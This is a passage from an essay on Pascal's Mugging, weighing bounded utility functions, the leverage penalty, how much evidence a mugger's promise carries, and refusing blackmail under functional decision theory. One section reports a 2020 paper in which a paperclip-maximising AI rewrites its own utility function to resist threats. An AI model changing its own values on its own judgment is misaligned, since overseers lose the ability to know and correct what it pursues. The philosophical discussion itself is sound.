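The derivation fails if the man's credence falls as the prize grows. Refusing every promise then shows only that u(x) never exceeds 1/p(x), where p(x) is his credence in a promise of x days, and this limit rises with x. On the sliding scale that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tried, the limit is 10^6 × (x + 1,000) Utils. A man who values every day at one Util stays far below this limit, so he refuses any single promise, however large, even though his utility function is unbounded.

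This man and Jacqueline will behave identically when a mugger stops them. To tell them apart, we would have to fix the odds. A fair coin has about a one-in-9-quadrillion chance of landing heads 53 times in a row. Suppose someone you trust completely offers you x happy days if it does, in exchange for one happy day now. If no x would tempt you, your ceiling is at most about 9 quadrillion Utils. But hardly anyone could trust another person that completely about 3^^^^3 days. So it can be hard to know, even in your own case, whether you refuse the mugger because of your values or because of your doubts.

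### Can you choose to have a ceiling?

An agent that expects to be mugged may want a ceiling on its utility. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and meets someone who threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout an infinitely large universe. The paper suggests that such an AI might change its own utility function so that giving in to such threats would no longer maximise utility.

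But an agent has to use its current values to decide whether to make the change. By Pascal's current values, turning down each offer like Bostrom's would lose him 99 Utils in expectation, so he would regard a ceiling as a serious handicap. A ceiling could help him against threats if a reputation for refusing would keep muggers away, but he might be able to get that reputation while still caring about everything he cares about now.

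A ceiling on utility would also change his choices when no mugger is involved. On Jacqueline's scale, he would prefer 27,000 happy years for certain to a 99 per cent chance of a trillion. If he doesn't already have that preference, keeping his wallet seems a poor reason to adopt the ceiling.

A utility function should reflect what a person cares about, so choosing values in order to refuse the mugger is much like choosing credences in order to refuse. Someone who bounds his utility function because muggers keep taking his money has not learned that the people they threaten matter less than he thought.

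Theorists have nevertheless proposed ceilings on utility to escape paradoxes. The best-known is the St. Petersburg paradox, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected winnings are infinite, but nobody would give a fortune to play. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) reports Karl Menger's argument that the only way to resolve it is to assume an upper limit to utility. It also reports Martin's objection that any such limit is subjective, would differ greatly between people, and can't apply to those who always want more money.

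Neither of Martin's points counts against a ceiling as a description of one person's values. Values do differ between people, and Jacqueline always wants more happy days too, even though she has a ceiling.

The utility function may not be up for grabs, as the slogan goes, but a person can still be wrong about hers. The set of prime numbers is not up for grabs either, yet it took a proof to show that it is infinite. Nobody knows all her utilities directly. If a woman is sure that she would refuse the 53 coin tosses at any prize, that is some evidence that her utility function has a ceiling, which she can weigh against her belief that every life counts the same. If she concludes that there is a ceiling, she has discovered it in the values she already had.

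### Looking for the ceiling

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post from October 2025, defends bounded utility partly on these grounds. It also cites a theorem by Vann McGee about infinite sequences of bets, but introspection is a large part of its author's reason for having a bound. When he tries to imagine an ideal world and then improve it, each change seems to add less than the last, as though he were approaching an optimum. If he cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe, he could always improve the world by adding more, and the improvements would never get smaller. He allows that some people may have values like that.

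It is hard to know what this is evidence of. A person who tries to picture a world twice as good as an excellent one may fail because there is no such world, or because she can't picture it. Nobody can picture a quadrillion people, let alone 3^^^^3. One commenter on the post wondered whether the feeling merely reflects how we get used to good things, and thought that utility might have no lower bound even if it has an upper one.

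*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* mentions a biological argument that subjective value must stop rising at some point because neurons can fire only so fast. That may be true of how good things feel, but the woman who cares about the mugger's victims is not trying to maximise a feeling. The same paper describes how our moral intuitions become numb to very large numbers of deaths, which most people would call a failure to appreciate how bad the deaths are.

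Choices between gambles may be more informative than pictures of utopia. Suppose humanity could either become a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 per cent chance of dying out today. The gamble has ten times as many happy lives in expectation, but most people would surely refuse it. A dislike of tiny probabilities can't explain their refusal, because 10 per cent isn't tiny.

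Still, this shows at most that extra lives add less and less value, not that their total value has a ceiling. A man might value any number of happy days by how many digits the number has, so that 1 day is worth 1 Util and 1,000 days are worth 4. His returns diminish much faster than Jacqueline's do at first. But if his credence in the promise stays at one in 10 quadrillion, Bostrom's mugger can still get his wallet by promising a number of days with more than 10 quadrillion digits. A tower of four threes has only 3.6 trillion digits, which is too few, but a tower of five has more than enough.

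Having a best possible outcome doesn't settle the matter either. The economist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports his argument and finds it convincing, but points out that it doesn't rule out *infinite* utilities. A person could consistently value one outcome infinitely more than everything else. She would then have a best outcome, but any fixed chance of it would still be worth more to her than her wallet, as in Pascal's Wager. She is safe from the mugger only if her best outcome is finitely better than keeping her wallet.

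### What a ceiling costs

Near the ceiling of a bounded utility function, improvements that sound enormous add almost no utility. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines someone with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, who will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, he can have 10^(10^(10^10)) years instead, if he lets his chance of survival fall by one part in a million. Similar offers follow, free of charge, and each looks like a very good deal. After accepting about 2.3 billion of them, he will almost certainly die within the hour, and has a 1-in-10^1000 chance of a life whose length in years is a tower of tens more than 2 billion levels high.

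Pascal would take every one of these offers. Jacqueline would refuse the first, because she would lose about 0.8 Utils, nearly a happy day, and the extra years would add almost nothing to a total that is already almost at its ceiling. She would not pay the penny even if her chance of survival stayed at 80 per cent, which sounds mad too. A higher ceiling would let her accept more of the offers, but anyone who thinks the last position is worse than the first has to refuse at least one. Yudkowsky, who credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, admitted that the dilemma confused him.

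Ceilings can also make a person's choices depend on goods that she can't affect. If Jacqueline cares about everyone's happy days, past and future, then the value of another day depends on how many there have already been. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because an altruist with a ceiling might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding what risks to take for people alive today. Beckstead and Thomas count such dependence on remote events among the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism.

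Jacqueline has a good answer, because on her scale every day is worth the same fraction less than the one before. A million happy days in Egypt would therefore reduce the values of her wallet and the mugger's prize by the same proportion, to about 37 per cent of what they were, and she would decide as if the Egyptians had never lived. This also answers a commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who feared that anyone approaching their utility ceiling would suffer "utility death" and become too jaded to care about anything new. Jacqueline's utilities all shrink together, so she still wants the next day as much as ever relative to her other options.

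This answer no longer holds once the scale has a floor. Without a floor, extending the same scale downwards makes each day she loses matter slightly more than the last, and her possible losses grow without limit. A scale with both a ceiling and a floor has to be steeper in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so her position on it matters. In an almost perfect world, a wallet would add very little and nearly the whole scale would lie below her, so a threat would be harder to ignore than in an ordinary world.

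A ceiling on utility troubles most altruists because it seems to stop them from counting lives equally. Its defenders can fairly reply that no particular person's life is worth less than anyone else's, and that only the value of adding one more life falls when the number is already very large. But this distinction doesn't help someone who believes that a woman's suffering matters no less when a quadrillion others are suffering too.

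Kosonen shows that the conflict with individual interests can be sharper than this. If we measure the goodness of outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being, and then bound the utility of the total, we will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some. For example, suppose that Jacqueline can either give 1,000 people 10,000 more happy days each, or toss a coin that gives them 22,000 days each on heads and nothing on tails. The sure option gives 10 million days in total, which takes her above 999,900 Utils, while the coin gives her only a half chance of less than 1 million Utils. She picks the sure option, although the coin would give each person 11,000 days in expectation.

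Jacqueline might reply that the coin could leave all of them with nothing at once, and that someone responsible for the whole group should avoid this. The reply has some force. But each of them can answer that her own prospects are the same whether or not the others lose with her. If she cares only about her expected number of days, she would rather have had the coin.

A bounded utility function need not make someone insensitive to ordinary differences in number. *Unbounded linear utility functions?*, a post in favour of bounds, discusses Yudkowsky's complaint that people will pay about as much to save a few thousand birds as to save a hundred times as many. A commenter on the post explains why bounded utility doesn't justify this. If 10 million birds out of 100 billion drown each year, saving 200,000 rather than 2,000 barely changes the total. Any reasonably smooth utility function is nearly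 linear over such a small range, so saving a hundred times as many birds is worth nearly a hundred times as much.

Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a ceiling low enough to matter in practice looks like indifference to large numbers, while an astronomically high one might as well not be there. Some ceilings avoid both problems. The full lifetimes of 8 billion people, at 30,000 days each, total 240 trillion days. On a scale like Jacqueline's but with a ceiling of 10 quadrillion Utils, the last of those days would still be worth about 98 per cent of the first. A person with that scale could count the lives of everyone on Earth almost equally and still refuse Bostrom's mugger.

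How high she can set her ceiling depends on her credence that the mugger is honest. If she thought the chance was one in a billion, she would need a ceiling no higher than a billion Utils to be sure of refusing him, which is far too low to value each of 240 trillion days equally. The same post on unbounded linear utility gives a harder case, a 0.001 per cent chance that someone will create and torture 10^100 people. Its author thinks few people would spend all our resources to prevent this, but a commenter replied that such a chance would "freak me out". Anyone whose utility function had a floor low enough to reflect that reaction would be open to a great many threats.

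This is why *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* goes too far in claiming that muggers can't exploit a person with a bounded utility function. Kosonen notes that someone with a high enough upper bound will also pay. Someone with an upper bound of 20 quadrillion Utils, on a scale otherwise like Jacqueline's, would hand over the wallet at Bostrom's odds for a promise of 14 quadrillion happy days. A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* concludes that if the bounds are wide enough, the mugging will still work "perfectly well".

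Pascal's Mugging works somewhat less well against someone whose utility function is bounded. With unbounded utility and a fixed credence in the mugger's promise, a payer will give up anything if the promised number is large enough. A bound sets a minimum credence for each demand, however much the mugger promises. For example, 20 years of happy life are worth about 7,300 Utils to Jacqueline, and a mugger who demanded them would have to persuade her that there was at least a 0.7 per cent chance he was honest. Promising even more days would not lower that threshold, so he would have to produce some evidence.

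## How the answer depends on the facts, and what the mugger's claim proves

In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger his wallet with only the mugger's word to go on. A critic who accepts how much Pascal values happy days, and accepts his decision rule, has to say that Pascal gives the mugger's word too much weight. Whether he does depends partly on what the world is like.

The mugger's honesty also matters less than how much paying changes Pascal's chance of getting the happy days. Suppose a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension has already decided to give 1,000 quadrillion happy days to everyone he meets tonight. If he promises them to Pascal in return for his wallet, he is telling the truth, but Pascal would gain nothing by paying because he would get the days anyway.

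### What paying changes

Let p₁ be Pascal's chance of the prize if he pays and p₀ his chance of it if he refuses. If the prize is worth V and the wallet is worth c, paying has the higher expected utility when

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c.

Bostrom's Pascal takes p₀ to be zero, and Hiller and Hasan object to this. In their dialogue, a Mysterious Stranger asks how likely it is that someone else in the alley will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days because he turned the mugger down. That sounds outlandish, but so does the mugger's story. If Pascal thinks the two equally likely, p₁ − p₀ is zero, and no promised reward is large enough to make him hand over his wallet.

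This works only if the two chances match very closely. With Bostrom's figures, Pascal should refuse if p₀ is more than 99 per cent of p₁. If the mugger promises 10^30 days and p₁ stays at one in 10 quadrillion, the two chances must agree to within one part in 100 trillion. Since the mugger can always promise more, Pascal is safe only if the chances are exactly equal.

Yudkowsky had already raised this difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging*. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into Heaven. Because the rewards in Pascal's Wager are infinite, it is easy to argue that the two possibilities cancel, but large finite rewards usually don't cancel exactly. An AI that calculated the probabilities with no bias toward finding them equal would act on whatever tiny difference it found.

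One commenter on the post replied that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause a near-infinity of deaths in some world outside ours, yet nobody hesitates to type it. Typing it might just as well save those lives, and we know of nothing that connects the letters with either result. But the mugger has told Pascal what will happen if he pays. Another commenter imagined a mugger who had made small threats before and had always kept his word. That record would surely make it at least slightly more likely that his next threat was honest.

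Hiller and Hasan's Stranger says that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to expect more in total from the remote chances on one side than from those on the other. Hiller and Hasan don't claim that every remote possibility has an exact counterpart. The Stranger admits that Pascal might have to accept the offer if the totals did differ.

This is a reasonable starting point, but a little evidence can change it. A man who has seen neither of two beaches may expect them to have the same number of pebbles. If he then hears that one beach is a yard longer, he should expect it to have slightly more. The mugger's promise may be evidence of this kind, and with stakes this large, even very slight evidence would be enough to change the answer. Pascal therefore needs to know how much evidence the promise provides.

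### What the mugger's words are worth

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest when written in odds. Let a *magician* be someone who has the powers and will keep his promise if Pascal pays, and let a *fraud* be any stranger without the powers. Then

odds of magician to fraud after the sentence = odds before it × (chance that a magician says it ÷ chance that a fraud says it).

Suppose that, before the stranger speaks, Pascal puts the odds that he is a magician at 1 to 5 × 10^21. If a magician would say the magic sentence in half of his encounters and a fraud in only one in a million, hearing it multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.000001, or 500,000. The odds rise to 1 to 10^16, which is almost exactly the credence of one in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal announces.

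Now suppose frauds learn that the sentence works on Pascal, and every fraud who meets him says it. Hearing the sentence now multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 1, or one half. They fall to 1 to 10 sextillion, so Pascal should trust the stranger less than he did before hearing it. The promise of 1,000 quadrillion days, which was worth 100 Utils to him when frauds seldom made it, is now worth a ten-thousandth of a Util, or about nine seconds of happiness, so he should keep his wallet.

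So the fact that anyone can exploit a payer should affect what he believes. Pascal welcomed Arnauld's news of the gang, but he should also have lowered his credence in each mugger's claim.

But this protection is limited, because even if frauds said the sentence every time, the multiplier would fall no lower than one half. An influx of frauds would lower the odds further, but only by another fixed factor. The mugger in our example can make up for the whole loss by adding six zeros to the number of days he promises. At odds of 1 to 10 sextillion, a septillion days (10^24) are again worth 100 Utils.

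Hiller and Hasan argue that the multiplier is well below one even without a gang. A being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, they argue, so the mugger's asking for it is evidence that he has no powers. This seems right about most powerful beings, though we know little about what they want. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky's later essay on the problem, the mugger asks because he wants a video of the encounter to make a point at a decision theory conference. Even if beings with such powers were a billion times less likely than frauds to ask for wallets, the mugger could offset this by adding nine zeros to the payoff he promises.

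Pascal also can't work out from the number of frauds whether the remote chances favour paying or refusing. Suppose that some powerful beings make the mugger's promise as a test and reward only the people who refuse. Paying raises Pascal's chance of the prize if honest magicians who make the promise are slightly more common than these testers, and lowers it if they are slightly rarer. Extra frauds reduce the chance of the prize from paying and the chance from refusing in the same proportion, so they never change which is larger. If the testers are more common, a larger promise gives Pascal more reason to refuse.

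Some commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* used ordinary experience to try to settle which is more common. One argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that the mugger claims not to be a person in the usual sense, so what we know about people may not apply to him, and that if he is lying about this, he opened with an outrageous lie for profit. Both points are sensible, but neither gives a reason for the two chances to be exactly equal.

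### A world in which paying is right

Imagine a city whose archives record 10 million payments to strangers who promised extra life. In 100 cases the stranger kept his promise, and the payer received 10,000 additional years of happiness. The other payers just lost their wallets, because every thief in the city makes the same promise. Some of those 100 payers still live in the city, and their neighbours' great-grandparents knew them as children. Nobody who refused a stranger has lived past 110.

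In the archive case, a payer has a 1-in-100,000 chance of about 3.65 million happy days, for an expected gain of 36.5 days. Pascal should therefore pay, by his own values. His sister Jacqueline, whose scale of value is capped at 1 million Utils, should pay too, since her expected gain is nearly 10 Utils and her wallet is worth 1. The fact that thieves profit from 99,999 of every 100,000 payments is no reason to refuse, because the odds drawn from the archive already include those payments.

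The archive doesn't support every promise equally well. If a stranger offers a trillion years instead of 10,000, Pascal has no record of anybody receiving so much. He might take the 100 honoured promises as evidence that the strangers could deliver a trillion years, or he might think they can't do more than they have done so far.

The facts also determine whether broken promises count against paying the next mugger. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern imagines a perverse god who controls most of the good in the universe and sends out muggers, only one of whom will keep his promise. Suppose the god sends a million, in random order. Pascal should give the first a one-in-a-million chance of being honest. If he has met every mugger so far and 999,990 have failed him, he should give the next a 1-in-10 chance. He then has a stronger reason to pay than ever before, though in most worlds so many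 broken promises would be a good reason to stop.

Gwern counters that for every story in which the odds improve with time, there is another in which they get worse. This is a fair warning against inventing gods, but it again depends on the stories balancing. Someone with evidence for the perverse god wouldn't have to treat the opposite story as equally likely.

### Credence that falls with the promise

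Pascal is safe from every single offer only if his credence that the mugger will deliver falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, and he needs some reason for it to fall that fast.

The philosopher Peter Baumann gave a reply of this kind in 2009, in the same issue of the journal *Analysis* as Bostrom's dialogue. According to the opening post of *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Baumann holds that Pascal's credence in the mugger's honesty should depend on how much the mugger promises. Gwern reports that Baumann called a credence independent of the amount "extremely implausible".

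He is clearly right about promises that people might keep by ordinary means, as Bostrom's Pascal recognized when the offers were in money. Threats work similarly. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* said he would worry if someone threatened to kill one person unless he paid $5,000, worry about a tenth as much if the threat were to kill 1,000 people, and ignore a threat to kill a million.

The opening post on LessWrong objects that the mugger would use the same magic to keep any promise. If Pascal grants a small chance that the magic exists, the magic need not be much less likely to work for a larger promise.

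One reader answered that what the mugger promises does matter. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10^30, and the mugger then promises only an easy card trick. Pascal's credence that the mugger can keep this promise should jump to about 0.8. The author replied that the mugger would presumably do the trick with his fingers, and that the chance of his doing it by magic remains minute.

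Pascal's credence in a promise therefore has two parts, the chance that the mugger keeps it by ordinary means and the chance that he keeps it by magic. The first quickly drops to almost nothing as the promise grows. The second falls too, since Pascal might think that magic has limits, but it never falls below the fixed credence, however small, that he gives to a magician who has no limits and always keeps his word. Baumann's reply works only if that credence is zero or Pascal has a reason to doubt a magician's word more as his promises grow. It is hard to see how Pascal could be entitled to certainty about any of this.

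Gwern argues that Pascal can't have a minimum credence, but the argument uses the wrong probabilities. The mugger might name any of infinitely many numbers, and if each had the same positive probability, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. That is impossible for the chances that he *names* each number, since he can name only one. But Pascal needs the chance that the mugger will deliver a number *if* he names it. These chances can add up to more than 1, so they could all be one in 10 quadrillion.

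Gwern favours a linear prior, meaning that Pascal's initial credence in a promise falls in proportion to the reward. He should think a promise 10 times larger is 10 times less likely, so its expected value stays the same. Gwern rejects a credence that falls faster, because a mugger could then split a $20 demand into 2,000 requests for a penny, each offering 1/2,000 of the reward. Pascal would believe the small promises much more readily and might accept all 2,000, even though he would have refused the single offer.

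But a linear prior has the same fault. If it gives every promise an expected value of 5 cents, Pascal will pay a penny for each of the 2,000 small promises, or $20 in all, but he won't pay $20 for the large one. He would value the two arrangements equally only if his credence didn't fall at all as the promises grew, and he was mugged because he had that kind of credence.

But Pascal may have good reason to treat them differently. A bank might well lend a man ten dollars 2,000 times, with each loan repaid before the next, and still refuse to lend him $20,000 at once. If either all 2,000 promises will be kept or none will, Pascal should give them the same credence as one large promise. Gwern's example shows that he should consider the whole bargain, but it doesn't show how fast his credence should fall.

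It is also dangerous to assume that an event is unlikely because it would be very good or very bad. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't dismiss the possibility just because it would kill everyone, since the number of people who would die doesn't affect whether the air burns.

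A lower fixed credence would be enough to justify refusing Bostrom's original offer. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says that he would put the chance of a random person being a Matrix Lord, a being who runs our world as a simulation, below 1 in 10^18. At that credence, the promised 1,000 quadrillion days are worth less than Pascal's wallet. Yudkowsky could even justify refusing an offer to save 10^100 lives. Halving the credence for each bit of complexity would offset 10^100 lives after about 332 bits, and a full description of the mugger's universe and state of mind might well be longer. But offsetting a googolplex of lives would take a description of about 10^100 bits, and nobody can plausibly say that the mugger's story is that complicated.

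### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He thought a random person's claims about their abilities should have little correlation with whether vast numbers of people get hurt. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* and named it the *leverage penalty*. It lowers the credence of a claim in proportion to the number of people one could affect if the claim were true.

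The reasoning depends on counting people. If N people exist and one person's choice settles the fate of them all, only one person in N can be the one who makes it. Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility. If up to 10 people can be responsible for an outcome, and up to 10 decisions can settle each person's fate, the proportion could be as high as 100 in N. Someone who knows nothing else about himself should therefore have a credence of at most k/N that N lives depend on him, where k doesn't grow with N. The expected number of lives at stake is

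k/N × N = k,

so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

Unlike Gwern's linear prior, this counting argument gives Pascal a reason to doubt the mugger that doesn't depend on wanting to keep his money. The same counting gives a person with one of N lottery tickets reason to doubt that it will win.

The penalty also works against Bostrom's mugger, though he offers all the days to Pascal himself. If Pascal lives 1,000 quadrillion days, he decides whether to have the rest on only one of them, so a randomly chosen day of his life is very unlikely to be that one. But the penalty does not apply if the mugger promises a single day of happiness intense enough to be as good as 1,000 quadrillion ordinary days, because there is then no large number of people or days among which Pascal's position would be rare.

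Gwern's first objection is that humanity would have to begin with a credence of only one in hundreds of billions, or trillions, that it can do anything about global warming, because so many future people would benefit. That seems absurdly pessimistic, but it is only the starting point before looking at any evidence. A bit of evidence is the amount that doubles the odds, so 40 bits are enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one against.

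Yudkowsky's example is much larger. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, and he supposes that the galaxies we can reach might support 10^80 centuries of life. With his allowance for shared influence, the initial chance of being one of the few whose actions settle that future is about 1 in 10^68, and overcoming those odds takes roughly 226 bits of evidence. A person can get that much by looking around the room, provided that hardly anyone except early humans on Earth has experiences like hers. Simulations of such humans would weaken the evidence. So the penalty doesn't stop a person from believing that she occupies a rare and important position.

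The second objection is that, in an infinite universe, everyone could affect N other people. An infinite population is large enough for each person to have a separate group of N to affect, so such influence is no longer limited to one person in N. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite networks of causes and suggests that infinity may be the problem. He may be right, but his reply makes the defence against a mugger depend on an unsettled question in cosmology, as Gwern complains.

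The penalty also has to leave k small. If k is 1, the mugger's offer to save 3^^^3 people for $5 saves one life on average, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines someone who haggles the mugger down to a penny for 3^^^3/500 lives, at odds of 500 in 3^^^3, and happily accepts. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older complexity penalty. Without both, the expected values of all the possible promises would also add up to infinity. Peter de Blanc studied this kind of failure in general form.

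### When strong evidence stops counting

The strongest objection to the leverage penalty comes from Yudkowsky himself. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. A man refuses because he thinks the chance that he could affect so many lives is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The man still refuses, because even this isn't enough evidence to overcome such a low prior probability.

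His arithmetic is correct. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, he needs more than 10^100 bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, he would take in only about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. He could never fully trust even those, because his neurons might have produced the whole experience by accident. Similarly, Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says that if he tossed 50 heads in a row, he would worry that he was mad or in a faulty simulation before he got excited about his winnings.

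A few days later, the man is at work in a physics institute when a colleague shows him some simple equations that explain dark energy. They fit all the telescope data, and no mugger is involved. But the equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people if we don't destroy ourselves first, so he concludes that the equations must be wrong.

A strict leverage penalty would make the man reject a well-supported theory because of what somebody might eventually do with it, and no experiment could change his mind. This is much worse than refusing a beggar with a portal. The equations are just as likely to be true even if they would let our descendants create many people.

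Yudkowsky considers a milder version in which the man does respond to the portal. Suppose the offer is to save 3^^^3 people, and the portal is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The man's credence rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3. He still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but paying now saves a billion lives in expectation, so he hands over the five dollars.

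Under this rule, the mugger gets paid according to the strength of his evidence, however many lives he mentions. The rule produces good behaviour, but the beliefs behind it remain strange. The physicist could work hard to protect the googolplex of future people while being sure they will never exist. If offered an even one-dollar bet on whether their creation is possible, he would bet against it despite all the evidence for the equations. Yudkowsky calls this line of reasoning "a bit suspicious".

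He would respond to the portal by paying and reconsidering the credence he started with. An agent with well-chosen credences hardly ever gets strong evidence for something it gave a probability of 10^-100. If it seems to have, either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the original estimate was wrong. Sensible people react to great surprises this way, but it gives the mugger a clever reply.

The mugger only asks Yudkowsky to imagine the portal, which Yudkowsky has admitted would persuade him if he saw it. By his own generous estimate, no human experience can multiply the odds of a hypothesis by more than 10^(10^26). If seeing the portal would persuade him by Bayes' rule, his credence in the mugger's claim can't now be much below 1 in 10^(10^26). A promise of 3^^^3 lives easily outweighs those odds, so he should pay now.

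Yudkowsky admits that his refusal is incoherent but thinks this is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power. Someone who hasn't worked out everything his beliefs imply may give a theorem a 50 per cent probability, then see a helpful lemma and realise he should have given it a much higher one. Likewise, Yudkowsky would realise he had misjudged the mugger's story if he saw a real portal, but he learns nothing by imagining one.

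The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't help an agent whose credences are coherent. Such an agent has to either refuse every promise or stay open to persuasion about all of them. If some possible experience could persuade it of any promise, however large, its credence in the largest promises has a minimum, which a mugger can exploit. If no experience could, it may one day have to reject something like the dark energy equations. An agent with a utility function like Jacqueline's avoids this choice, because it can believe in a googolplex of future people without valuing them so much that they control all its decisions.

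### Evidence or wishful thinking

Pascal might lower his credence when he hears about the gang, and again when he works out that he will lose 27 years of happiness by paying every mugger. Both are reactions to being exploited, but only the first responds to evidence, because the gang's existence affects how often frauds say the magic sentence.

A sound reason for doubt should also persuade Pascal's friend Arnauld, who has no money at stake. Arnauld should therefore be moved by news of the gang but not by Pascal's likely losses. The leverage penalty does fairly well on this test. People who stand next to someone with power over N lives are nearly as rare as people who have such power, so Arnauld has almost the same reason as Pascal to doubt that Pascal has it.

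Pascal should also be willing to raise his credence when the facts change. If he moves to a town where nobody has heard of the trick, the same claim from the mugger is a million times stronger as evidence, on the figures used earlier. He should then take the mugger more seriously, even if he loses his wallet as a result.

Some proposals are defended on practical grounds rather than as evidence. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* knew of no reason, apart from Pascal's Mugging itself, why an agent's credences should fall fast enough to offset its utilities. He was still tempted to require this for "mental stability", because he thought being open to the mugging was such a serious flaw. That may be a good rule for designing an agent, but it gives the agent no reason to think that large promises are false.

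Yudkowsky recognizes this problem. Part of his case for the leverage penalty is that expected utilities don't converge without it, which is a reason to *want* it to be correct. He therefore asks what kind of reality would make it correct. His tentative answer is a collection of universes in which simpler universes have a larger share of existence, and each universe divides its share among everything it contains. A person in a universe of 3^^^3 people would then have only a tiny share. He says he is confused about the idea, and it is not an established fact.

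A defender of such penalties can reply that we need some credences before we have any evidence. For example, we start out preferring simple hypotheses to complicated ones, and we can't justify this by its past success without relying on the same preference. We accept it partly because we couldn't learn or plan without it. If that is legitimate, it may also be legitimate to start by strongly doubting that vast numbers of lives depend on oneself.

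This is the best defence of a penalty chosen for its practical results, and I don't think anyone can dismiss it as wishful thinking.

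## Choosing a policy in advance when muggers respond to it

Pascal could also decide how to treat muggers before he meets one. Deciding in advance can affect who approaches him, which he can no longer do once a mugger has stopped him in the alley. If a policy of paying attracts muggers, being exploitable might give him a reason, by his own values, to refuse, even if each payment looks worthwhile when he makes it.

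### Refusing blackmail

The clearest example, which involves no magic, is a blackmail case in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim, and she has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right.

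A victim who receives her letter must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, so the best act is to pay. But a person who would refuse never receives the letter, so a policy of refusing costs nothing, which is $1,000 less than a policy of paying.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar case and recommend policy selection. The agent lists everything it might observe, chooses the best complete plan for responding, and then follows that plan whatever it observes. They argue that this agent has an advantage over one that waits for each observation and then picks the best act, because it can always choose a plan that copies the other agent's responses, while the other agent can't always copy its plan.

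One source of the idea is Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which first stated what became *updateless decision theory*. The theory is called updateless because the agent settles its policy before it updates its beliefs on what it sees. Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, *functional decision theory*, is closely related. Their agent, Fiona, asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. She takes into account that a good predictor has a model of the same procedure, so if its output were different, the prediction would have been different too.

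This matters if the muggers have already studied Pascal. Suppose a gang compiled a file on his character last year, and today he is considering a vow never to give in to threats. The vow can't change the file, so he may see no point in making it if he considers only what it would cause. But a good enough file would let the gang predict whether he would make the vow. Soares and Fallenstein use a case with this structure, in which the blackmailer has an agent's original source code, to argue that a better decision theory must consider more than the causal effects of a choice.

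Not everyone accepts that a rational person refuses once the threat has arrived. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of *Functional Decision Theory*, defends the usual view with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she expected you to leave the first box behind. The reviewer thinks it is rational to take both, because this is certain to get you $1,000 more than taking only the second, although most people who take both find the second box empty. By the same reasoning, a victim who has already received the blackmailer's letter should pay, even though people who would refuse do better.

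Pascal can avoid this dispute if he decides early enough and can bind himself to the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even agents who would pay after receiving the letter would spend money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. The two sides disagree about what a person should do if he failed to bind himself and now has to act.

### Threats from people who ignore the policy

If every mugger threatens only the people he expects to pay, this work on blackmail solves the threat version of Yudkowsky's 2007 puzzle, though not the whole puzzle. Pascal should then refuse, because each payment would cost him a wallet, and a policy of refusing would prevent both the threats and the payments.

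But some muggers may misjudge him, and others may not care whether he pays. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts 0.09 per cent of the time that a refuser will pay. On average, refusing then costs

0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900,

which is less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses. Fiona therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011 per cent, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they presumably meant 0.11.)

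Fiona's refusal therefore depends on the size of the threat. If the program would do a billion dollars of damage and the error rate stayed at 0.09 per cent, refusing would cost her $900,000 on average, and she would pay the $1,000. Functional decision theory changes which possibilities she compares, but she still multiplies harms by probabilities.

For Pascal, let r be the chance that, as a refuser, he meets someone who ignores his policy and will do a harm of H unless he pays. Let L be the total that a policy of paying would cost him, including everything he gives to the muggers it attracts. If paying would avert the harm, he should refuse when

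r × H < L.

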